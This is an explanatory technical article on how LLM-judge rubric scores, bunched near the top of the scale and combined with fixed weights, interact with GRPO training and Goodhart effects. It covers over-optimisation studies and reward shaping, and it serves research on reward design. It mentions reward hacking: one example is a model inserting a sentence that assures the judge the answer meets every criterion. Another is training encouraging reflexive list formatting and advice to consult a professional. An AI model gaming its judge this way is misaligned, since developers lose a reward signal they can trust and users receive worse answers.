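# Goodhart's law in LLM-judge rewards: scores bunched near the top of the scale and fixed rubric weights

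## How a judge's rubric score becomes a training reward

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, and the idea now applies in any field where people use a number to guide decisions, including the training of large language models. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually adjust it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can do the scoring when the task is a sum with a known result or code that has to pass tests, but many requests, such as a medical question or an essay, can't be checked this way. For these, developers can use a second language model, the LLM judge,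 which scores each answer against a written list of criteria, the rubric.

The judge's score is a proxy reward, which training maximises in place of the gold reward, the quality that the developers actually want. Two features of such scores may widen the gap between proxy and gold. Scores can bunch near the top of the scale, so that a good answer and a very good one get similar scores. A rubric also typically adds different qualities, such as sound reasoning and clear writing, into one number, with weights fixed before training. Whether either feature stalls learning, pushes the model towards worse answers or makes no difference depends a good deal on how the training algorithm uses the score.

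### Scoring an answer against a rubric

Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes judges that compare two answers, score a single answer (say from 1 to 5), or score an answer alongside a reference solution. Wolfe also notes that judges may be biased towards longer answers, their own output, or particular scores regardless of the answer's quality. A rubric leaves the judge less latitude by spelling out what to look for. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) represents a rubric as a set of weighted criteria and the reward as the weighted sum of the criterion scores.

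In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such checklists to train a model on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote a separate rubric for each question, based on a reference answer, and labelled every item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). The team then tried two ways of turning the checklist into one number.

Explicit aggregation is a weighted average. The judge rules on each criterion separately, and papers often call it a verifier in this role. Its verdict vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it does not, and with wᵢ for the weight of the criterion the reward is

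reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential items, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, and worded the Pitfall items so that an answer earns credit by avoiding the mistake. One of their sample questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric has two Essential items (the right formula, and a recommendation of about 150 mEq), three Important ones, one Optional and one Pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that gets everything right except the recommended dose earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that misses only the Optional item earns 0.94. An answer that meets all seven items earns 1, and no further improvement can raise its reward.

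Implicit aggregation leaves the arithmetic to the judge. It receives the whole checklist, with the category labels, and returns a single whole-number rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to run from 0 to 1. The prompt tells the judge to consider the items "holistically", so nobody can read off what weight each item carried in a given rating. There are also only ten possible rewards. (Implicit aggregation nevertheless came out ahead in the team's own comparison.)

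The examples from here on use a simple invented scheme. A judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 on reasoning, instruction-following and communication, and the reward weights these ratings 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An answer with 8 for reasoning and 9 for each of the others gets 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.5. The weights determine how much a gain in one rating offsets a loss in another, so a model that loses two points on reasoning and gains five on communication gets the same reward.

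Real rubrics label their criteria in much the same way. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. No axis is called "reasoning"; accuracy and completeness are the closest. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria an answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive points in the rubric. Negative scores are set to 0.

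Ravichandran and colleagues describe a haemophilia patient whose bleeding will not stop. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user at once to call for help, subtracts 10 for failing to do so, and gives 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The answer mentioned fluids but neither the call for help nor a dose, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, which the scoring rule converts to 0. Omitting the call for help lowered the raw total by 20 points, because the answer missed the 10 points for including it and lost another 10 for leaving it out.

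HealthBench's axes have no fixed weights, though. How much communication counts depends on how many points the physicians gave to communication criteria in that conversation, so the benchmark is less rigid than the 0.5/0.3/0.2 scheme. The judge grades one criterion at a time. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries on medical topics, kept HealthBench's grading prompt and sent each pair of answer and criterion to the judge in a separate request. Of the study's 41,180 criteria, 28,962 (about 70 per cent) were presence-based, meaning that an answer meets them by including something, and the other 12,218 described content that the answer should avoid.

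The same design has moved from evaluation into training. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on clinical decisions in hospitals, uses HealthBench's five axes, point range and scoring rule, and requires at least one criterion per axis. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health evaluation, also groups its 23 criteria under headings that include communication quality and instruction following, and allows partial credit on four of them.

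### From the score to an update of the model

Gunjal and colleagues trained their model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO is common in this line of work, and nine of the nineteen methods in the main table of Shan and Shao's survey use it or an extension of it.

For each prompt, the current model writes a group of answers, 64 in the case of *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The judge scores all of them. The algorithm then works out the advantage of each answer, that is, how far its reward rᵢ lies above or below the rest of the group:

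Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in that answer if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger this effect. A clipping rule limits how much the update can change any one token's probability.

An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. If a lenient judge adds two points to every answer, the mean also rises by two and the advantages stay the same. Doubling all the scores also leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation doubles too. A group with ratings of 2, 2, 2 and 10 therefore has the same advantages as a group with 9, 9, 9 and 10. In both groups, they are about −0.58 for each of the three lower answers and 1.73 for the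 best one. If all four ratings are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, a comparison of training recipes on mathematics problems, point out that when the answers in a group earn nearly the same reward, the standard deviation is very small and dividing by it can make the update too large. They found training more stable and more effective without the division when rewards were highly concentrated, as they are on easy problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes how the division biases training towards questions on which the answers hardly differ. Both discuss the problem in terms of right and wrong answers. Using a judge adds another concern, because a small difference in score may be the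 judge's error.

Standard GRPO includes a penalty to discourage the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model in training and a reference model, usually the model as it was at the start. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and it is zero when they agree. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and put the penalty in the training loss rather than the reward, so the penalty doesn't enter the advantages.

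Some teams leave the penalty out. *AgentMath* (2025) dropped it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also trains without it. Both papers concern mathematics, where a known answer makes it harder for bad work to score high, so leaving out the penalty is probably riskier with an LLM judge.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart originally wrote that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when the proxy is optimised. The paper separates four mechanisms, each of which has a counterpart in the scoring of answers.

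- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Whoever selects the highest scores also selects errors in the scoring: the top-rated answer of sixteen is probably good, but it is also likelier than the others to be one that the judge overrated.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer answers may be better within the usual range, and a model that keeps lengthening them passes the point where length helps.
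- Causal Goodhart follows from mistaking a correlation for a cause. If informative answers happen to run long, padding an answer raises its score without informing anybody.
- Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with aims of its own that works on the measure. A model might insert a sentence assuring the judge that the answer meets every criterion.

The two examples about length are adapted from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who also worked out what noise alone can do. Take a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. For every point by which the proxy exceeds its average, the expected gold reward exceeds its own average by

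Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

When a judge's scores contain as much noise as real variation in quality, half of each apparent gain is real. That fraction shrinks as the noise grows but never turns negative. This simple kind of regressional Goodhart therefore makes gains smaller than they appear, but it cannot make answers worse.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In its proofs, which form holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If very large errors are not rare enough, selecting hard for high scores mainly picks outputs with those errors. The extremal variant is also hard to predict from typical outputs, which *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of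 problems in the theory of artificial agents, attributes to its sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up.

### The experiment behind the word "over-optimisation"

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a model can maximise a proxy before real quality suffers. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so their gold standard was a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a network that outputs a score for an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers by preference, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels to serve as proxies. A language model then maximised a proxy's score while the researchers tracked quality with the gold model's scores.

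They used two methods of optimisation: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell, although the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n the gold score fitted a simple curve,

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and R is the gain over that model. (This β is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient.) The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it has vanished. The researchers settled on the curve with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, which makes it a real prediction. For reinforcement learning the curve has log d in place of d inside the bracket. Larger proxies and more preference data both improved the final gold scores. Gao and colleagues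 attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, and they did not expect their models to be capable of the adversarial kind.

Over-optimisation, in the sense that comes from this work, means training past the point where increases in the proxy reward stop raising the gold reward or start to lower it. Some authors use the word only when the gold reward falls.

In this experiment, models trained with a KL penalty stopped moving away from the starting model earlier, but at any given distance from it, their gold scores were no better than those of models trained without the penalty. The effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

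How far, then, should a model go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Allowing K to grow beyond about log M therefore buys nothing and risks over-optimisation, and since the logarithm grows slowly, even ten times the data justifies only a modest extra distance. The formula fitted their measurements closely (R² of 97 to 99 per cent).

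Both experiments studied reward models that learned from comparisons. If developers instead prompt an off-the-shelf model to judge with a rubric, they have no M from which to calculate a safe distance. Unlike a rubric, the reward models also had no written weights or fixed maximum score. Over-optimisation can evidently occur without bunched scores or fixed weights, so these are not necessarily the cause when it occurs in a run that has them.

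### Ceiling compression

Ceiling compression occurs when most answers score at or near the maximum, so real differences in quality hardly show. Papers also call it saturation or score compression. In their discussion of extremal Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant note that an instrument for measuring wind speed may read too low in winds faster than it was designed to measure. Its readings for a gale and a hurricane may then be similar, much as compressed scores are for answers of different quality.

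Scores are compressed when answers of different quality get the same score. On a whole-number scale, this happens when the judge rarely gives anything but 8, 9 or 10. With a checklist, it happens when several answers meet every item, as in the bicarbonate example. High scores alone are not compression, and they may be correct if the model already answers that kind of question well. Even a judge that scores every answer two points too high does no harm under GRPO if it can still rank them, because subtracting the group mean removes the excess.

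In the illustrative scheme, suppose that sixteen answers to a prompt differ considerably in their reasoning, but the judge gives them all 9 for reasoning and 9 for instruction-following. For communication, fifteen get 9 and one gets 10, so fifteen answers have a reward of 9.0 and one has 9.2. After division by the standard deviation, the answer with 9.2 has an advantage of 3.87, exactly what it would have if it alone had solved a problem that the other fifteen got wrong. The advantage is the same whether the extra point reflects clearer writing or random variation in the judge's scoring.

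## Theory: why errors near the top of the scale matter most

A judge that misranks two poor answers does little harm, because training makes both rare. Misranking a good answer and an excellent one is more serious, because a well-trained model writes mostly good or excellent answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, expressed this as a formula and concluded that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the best answers.

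### How training weights high scores

Zhang and colleagues write r* for an answer's gold reward and r for its proxy reward. They describe the judge's errors by a function f, so that r = f(r*). A perfect judge has f(r*) = r*, and a judge that reverses the scale has f(r*) = 1 − r*.

Training maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. This problem has a known exact solution. In the best possible trained model, the probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

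π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose that two answers were equally likely at first and that their proxy rewards differ by 0.1. After training with β = 0.1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.02 it is 148 times as likely, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

Proposition 1 in the paper gives the quality of the trained model's answers. If R is the gold reward of a random answer from the starting model, and E[…] is an average over such answers, then for a given prompt

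mean gold reward after training = E[R × exp(f(R)/β)] / E[exp(f(R)/β)]

This is a weighted average of the quality of the starting model's answers, in which the weights grow exponentially with the judge's score.

Theorem 1 adds two assumptions. Quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that an answer with quality 0.9 is better than 90 per cent of what the starting model writes. The function f may reorder the answers, but the scores must have the same distribution as the true qualities. The mean gold reward is then

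∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the answers that score u. Under these assumptions the KL divergence depends only on β, so good and bad judges move the model equally far. The mean gold reward is also the win rate against the starting model, because quality is a rank here.

Because of the exponential, the highest-scoring answers dominate the trained model's output. At β = 0.1, the highest-scoring tenth of answers accounts for 63 per cent of what the model writes, and the lower half for less than 1 per cent. The table gives mean quality after training with each of three judges, calculated from Theorem 1. One judge is perfect, one reverses the ranking of the worst half of the answers, and one reverses the ranking of the best half. Before training, mean quality is 0.50.

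| β | KL divergence | Perfect judge | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

At β = 0.1, reversing the best half lowers mean quality by 0.30. The same mistake in the worst half lowers it by 0.002, about 150 times less. As β shrinks, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the last column rises and then falls, much like the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. As β approaches zero, the last column returns to 0.50, and all the benefit of training is lost.

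Zhang and colleagues plotted such curves for several patterns of error. When the judge misranked the top answers, the win rate looked acceptable close to the starting model but fell sharply further from it. When the judge ranked only the top 10 per cent correctly and misgraded everything else, the win rate approached the ideal curve at moderate KL divergence. When it ranked the top 40 per cent correctly, the win rate came close to the ideal even with the worst possible ranking of the rest.

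The 10 per cent result holds only if training moves the model some distance from its starting point. If the judge reverses everything below the top tenth, the formula gives a mean quality of only 0.64 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.90 for a perfect judge. At β = 0.02, where the KL divergence is 2.9, the two are nearly equal (0.97 and 0.98). With a judge that gets the top 40 per cent right, mean quality is already 0.89 at β = 0.1.

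### How far the assumptions hold

Assuming that quality is uniformly distributed is mild, since any continuous measure of quality becomes uniform when converted to percentile ranks among the starting model's answers. But a loss in percentiles can differ from a loss in real quality. If the best tenth of those answers are all about equally good, misranking them can lower the result by up to ten percentiles while hardly changing real quality. In the theory, errors near the top influence the result most, but how much a user would notice depends on how much the top answers differ in quality.

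The function f also gives the same score to all answers of the same quality. Real judges don't do this, and may for instance rate the longer of two equally good answers higher. The formula still holds if f⁻¹(u) stands for the average quality of the answers that score u. The outcome then depends on whether the answers with the very highest scores are, on average, the best ones.

A bigger simplification is the assumption that training reaches the exact optimum. That optimum raises the probability of any high-scoring answer, even one that the starting model would almost never write, whereas in practice a model learns from the answers it samples. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed the path that training takes under policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. They proved that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable answers have a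 negligible effect on the result, even if training uses the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. An absurd answer that would get full marks may therefore do no harm if the model is extremely unlikely to write it.

The guarantee weakens as training continues, because it covers only answers below a probability limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. The proof also applies only to a simplified model with a single prompt. Still, it suggests that the first errors to worry about are those on high-scoring answers that the model already writes fairly often.

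### What a ceiling does to the optimum

Theorem 1 does not cover ceiling compression, because it assumes that the judge leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. A judge that gives the best 40 per cent of answers the same score changes that distribution, and f⁻¹ no longer has a single value at the top. Proposition 1 does not require this assumption. The calculation below applies Proposition 1 to a simple ceiling and is not from Zhang and colleagues' paper.

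Let quality be uniform between 0 and 1, and let

f(r) = min(r, 1 − c)

This judge is accurate up to a quality of 1 − c and gives every better answer the score 1 − c. As β shrinks, answers below the ceiling lose their share of the probability. Those on the plateau all have the same score, so they keep the proportions in which the starting model wrote them. Their quality is spread evenly between 1 − c and 1, and the mean tends to

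1 − c/2

With c = 0.4, the model improves from 0.5 to a limit of 0.8, and optimising harder then has almost no effect. Compression alone therefore stalls learning but doesn't make answers worse. The KL divergence also stops growing, at log(1/c), or 0.92. With a perfect judge, the model would reach 0.85 at that divergence, only 0.05 higher. The main loss is the further improvement that a perfect judge would allow at larger divergences.

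Now suppose that the judge slightly favours the weaker answers on the plateau. It might, for example, give a small bonus for a confident tone that the most careful answers lack. Let the score on the plateau be

1 − c + ε(1 − r)

where ε is small and positive. The worst answer on the plateau then scores εc more than the best. Once β is small compared with εc, this difference dominates, and mean quality falls towards 1 − c, or 0.6 in the example. The bias determines how soon that happens. If it is worth 0.02 points across the whole plateau, quality peaks at about 0.77 when β is near 0.035 and has dropped to 0.68 at β = 0.004. The average score rises by only about a hundredth of a point during this decline, so a developer watching the reward curve would see a run that had levelled off.

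At 0.6 the model is still better than before training, because only good answers reached the ceiling. Quality falls further if poor answers reach it too, for example through verifier failure, where the judge credits criteria that an answer does not meet. If the worst tenth of the starting model's answers also receive the ceiling score, the average quality on the plateau is 0.65 instead of 0.8, even with no further bias. If the judge also slightly favours those poor answers, quality falls below 0.1, far worse than before training.

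These are results about where training ends up. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how long it takes to get anywhere. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is taken over the starting model's answers and averaged over prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy and holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly. In some cases, a perfectly accurate model with low variance teaches more slowly than a very inaccurate one with high variance. Reward variance also depends on the model in training, so a rubric that separates a weak model's answers well may hardly separate those of a stronger one.

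A ceiling can also slow learning by giving mediocre answers at the edge of the plateau as much reward as the best ones. Shang and colleagues found that policy gradient can stay near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time if the model is more likely to write them than the best ones. Scoring such mediocre answers too low can therefore speed up learning.

### Near-ties under GRPO

In the plateau example, a bias of 0.02 points did little damage until β was about as small as the bias. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, quality would stay close to its peak. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which for a given prompt has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.01, a β of 0.04 acts like one of 0.0004.

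A group whose scores are all tied produces no update, but even a small difference in one score produces a full-sized one. If seven of eight answers get 1.0 and one gets 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.033, and the advantages are +0.38 for each of the seven and −2.65 for the eighth. The advantages would be the same if the eighth answer had scored 0, so the algorithm penalizes an answer that lost a tenth of a point as heavily as one that failed completely.

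Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it is far too small to help here. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of reward signals for agents, gives a default of 10⁻⁶, and the standard deviation in the example is more than 30,000 times as large. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a variant of GRPO called DAPO discards groups without any signal. That doesn't help either, because one stray deduction is enough to keep a group in.

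Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, also criticise the extra weight that dividing by the standard deviation gives to questions on which the answers hardly differ, and call it a question-level difficulty bias. They note that reinforcement learning often rescales advantages, but usually over a whole batch, which doesn't change the relative weight of the questions. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, omits both this division and the division by answer length. In their experiments on mathematics problems, incorrect answers became much shorter with Dr. GRPO, but the comparison changed both terms at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

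With right-or-wrong rewards, the bias is limited. In a group of eight answers with at least one right and one wrong, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two questions by at most a factor of 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to recommend lists of items, derives this bound and shows that it fails for fractional rewards. If the reward is the share of people who named an item, a recommendation that one person in 40 named can get the same advantage as one that all 40 named. Rubric scores are also fractional, and when a rubric has many criteria, two scores can differ by very little.

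The paper treats this as a worst case. One run with fractional rewards diverged, its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different, smaller model and a length control, trained normally. The division even helped there, as it can when the small differences it magnifies are real.

Whether small score differences near the top of the scale reflect quality depends on how much the judge's scores vary for other reasons. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a judge's inconsistency as random error added to the true reward. This error affects the advantage, which depends on the answer's distance from the group mean. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, and an answer's true reward is one standard deviation above the mean of its group of eight. If the errors are as large as the true differences between answers, the answer's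 advantage has the correct sign about 86 per cent of the time. If compression shrinks the true differences to a fifth of the size of the errors, this drops to 58 per cent, little better than chance. The update stays about the same size because GRPO rescales each group to the same spread.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training language models as agents, reaches a similar result for the gradient. With the division, the minimum noise in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to its reward variance, so halving the spread of the true rewards quadruples this minimum if the underlying noise stays the same. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested removing the division, which improved results when rewards were dense and noisy but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

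Without the division, the update for the group with seven scores of 1.0 and one of 0.9 would be a tenth as large as for the group with a complete failure. That is sensible if the 0.1 deduction was a mistake. But if it reflects a real flaw, the model learns about the flaw only slowly, and the stall that Razin and colleagues describe returns. A developer with compressed scores can amplify the differences or have the model learn little from them, but neither choice restores the information that the scores have lost.

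### Deliberate ceilings

Some researchers flatten high rewards on purpose. Their argument starts from the same premise as *Chasing the Tail*, that rewards are least reliable near the top. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, and r_ref is the reward of a reference answer that is already good. Below the reference, u rises almost in line with r. Above it, u soon levels off.

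They illustrate the effect with two answers that would beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Under the raw reward with β = 1, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by 10. Under the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. A person would probably see little difference between the two answers, and the reward model may not be able to tell them apart reliably either.

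In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, models trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons at every distance from the starting model. They were also less prone to formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two shortcuts that the raw reward encouraged.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a hard cap on the reward r, min(r, 5.0), and smoother curves. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. Lowering the cap substantially reduced over-optimisation. Their preferred method uses the sigmoid of r − r_ref as the reward. After one pass through the training data, the model trained this way beat its starting point in 71 per cent of comparisons on a standard benchmark, adjusted for length, compared with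 0.1 per cent for the model trained on the raw reward. The reward model's scores had tracked independent judgements of quality up to an estimated preference of about 0.8 and became unreliable above that.

The evidence for any particular curve is less settled. Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid had a win rate of 48 per cent in the same comparison and did not prevent the decline in quality. The sigmoid also helped less under GRPO than under PPO, and less consistently. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 on the raw reward, and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw reward did slightly better than the sigmoid (0.84 against 0.81). Fu and colleagues think that much of the benefit under PPO comes from making the critic more stable, and GRPO has no critic.

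GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be another reason. If a group contains only two different scores, any transformation that keeps them different and in the same order leaves the advantages unchanged. A smooth curve shrinks the gap between two high scores, but the division stretches it again. A hard cap is more robust here because it turns high scores into exact ties, so their differences can no longer affect the update.

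A rubric score between 0 and 1 also cannot contain very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when such errors are not rare enough, even a KL penalty may fail to protect quality, and a model can achieve an arbitrarily high reward while its answers are no better than before. A bounded reward can still be over-optimised, as the plateau example shows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives another example, with only five possible outputs and errors of at most 0.9. When the judge overrates two rare, poor outputs, true quality rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 as optimisation gets stronger. When the error concerns an output that is already common, quality declines from the start.

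In the plateau calculation, strong optimisation without a ceiling moves the trained model's quality towards that of the highest-scoring answers. With a ceiling, quality approaches the average of all the answers on the plateau. A ceiling therefore helps if the answers the judge would otherwise score highest are worse than that average, and harms if they are better. For example, when the best 40 per cent of answers share a plateau, quality approaches 0.8. Without the ceiling, it would approach 1.0 if the judge ranked those answers correctly and 0.6 if it ranked them backwards.

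If scores are reliable near the top of the scale, magnifying differences there can help. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trained agents together with a critic that suggests improvements, and gave extra credit for gains close to the maximum score. Removing this extra credit worsened results in both test environments, especially in WebShop, a simulated online shop where scores were more often near the maximum. WebShop calculates its scores by fixed rules, so a small gain near the top is less likely to be noise than it would be with an LLM judge.

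A deliberate cap protects against judge errors better than scores that happen to bunch near the top. A cap is applied after the judge has scored, so it removes the judge's errors above the threshold along with the real differences. When the judge gives nearly every good answer a 9, most of the real differences are lost, but an occasional 8 or 10 may still be an error, and GRPO magnifies it.

Developers can also choose where to put a cap. Wang and colleagues usually set the reference for helpfulness at the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards for each prompt. They warn that training saturates too early if the reference is too low and that the transformation has no effect if it is too high. In the plateau calculation, mean quality can reach 0.925 with a hard cap at the 85th percentile, compared with 0.8 at the 60th. A rubric's scores reach their ceiling once answers meet all its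 criteria, which for a strong model may happen well below the 85th percentile.

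## Theory: what fixed weights reward once scores are added together

Scores may bunch near the top of the scale on some rubric dimensions but not others. For example, a judge may give nearly every answer 9 for reasoning but spread its communication scores over half the scale. When the reward adds the two, the communication scores determine which answers training reinforces, even if the rubric gives reasoning more than twice the weight.

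### Nominal and effective weight

The nominal weight of a dimension is the number in the rubric, such as 0.5 for reasoning. Its effective weight is the share of the reward differences within a group that the dimension actually produces. If wₖ is the nominal weight of dimension k and sᵢₖ is the score of answer i on it, the answer's distance from the group's mean reward is

rᵢ − r̄ = Σₖ wₖ (sᵢₖ − s̄ₖ)

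where r̄ and s̄ₖ are group means. If all the answers score the same on a dimension, sᵢₖ equals s̄ₖ for each of them and the term is zero. The dimension then cancels out of the advantage, whether its nominal weight is 0.05 or 0.95.

One way to put a number on the effective weight is to divide up the variance of the rewards:

effective weight of k = wₖ × Cov(sₖ, r) / Var(r)

The covariance Cov measures how much the scores on dimension k rise and fall with the total reward within the group. The effective weights add up to 1, but one can be negative if answers that score well on that dimension tend to have low totals. If the dimensions vary independently, each effective weight is proportional to wₖ² times the variance of the scores on that dimension.

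Suppose the scores in a group vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.2 for reasoning, 0.5 for instruction-following and 1.5 for communication. With nominal weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the effective weights are about 8, 18 and 73 per cent.

These shares also predict what training will improve first. In the optimum that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the probability of an answer grows with exp(r/β). For a small amount of optimisation, the mean score on each dimension therefore changes in proportion to Cov(sₖ, r), so a dimension's effective weight is its share of the initial increase in reward. In the example, the mean communication score would at first rise 22.5 times as fast as the mean reasoning score. Some methods avoid this by normalising each dimension's scores separately before adding them.

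Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, used fixed weights like these in training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to answer Chinese patients' medical questions. An LLM judge rated the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer on four 100-point scales. Its prompt set the weights at 35 per cent for logical coherence, 30 for accurate medical knowledge, 20 for considering alternative diagnoses, and 15 for depth and organisation. The weighted score was one of four terms in the reward. The others were a check for the required format tags, word overlap with a reference answer, and similarity in meaning to that answer, as estimated by another neural network. These four terms have weights too, but the paper does not give their values. (Its own proposal concerns something else, namely how strongly above-average and below-average answers should count in the update.)

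The effective weights in these runs are unknown, but the published results suggest that they differ between datasets. Zeng and colleagues report the average score of a single answer and the average best score among eight answers to the same question. The gap between them roughly measures how much scores vary among answers to one question. For the model trained with GRPO on urology questions, the gap was 0.032 for word overlap and 0.011 for similarity in meaning. On a broader set of medical consultations, the gaps were 0.020 and 0.055. With equal nominal weights, word overlap would probably have had the larger effective weight on the urology questions, and similarity in meaning on the broader set.

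### How a ceiling and fixed weights combine

Suppose a judge using the illustrative scheme gives four answers the same scores for reasoning and instruction-following but different scores for communication. The last two columns show the reasoning score each answer deserves and the total it would receive with that score.

| Answer | Reasoning | Instruction-following | Communication | Reward | Advantage | True reasoning | True total |
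|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 6 | 8.7 | −1.34 | 9 | 8.7 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8.9 | −0.45 | 8 | 8.4 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9.3 | +1.34 | 5 | 7.3 |
| D | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9.1 | +0.45 | 7 | 8.1 |

The judge ranks the answers C, D, B, A, which is the reverse of their true order. Training most strongly reinforces answer C, which has by far the worst reasoning, and discourages answer A, the best of the four. Communication has a nominal weight of 20 per cent but an effective weight of 100 per cent.

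Raising the nominal weight of reasoning doesn't help. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the rewards are closer together, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the four advantages don't change. Without the division, the wrong update would be a quarter as large but still point in the same direction.

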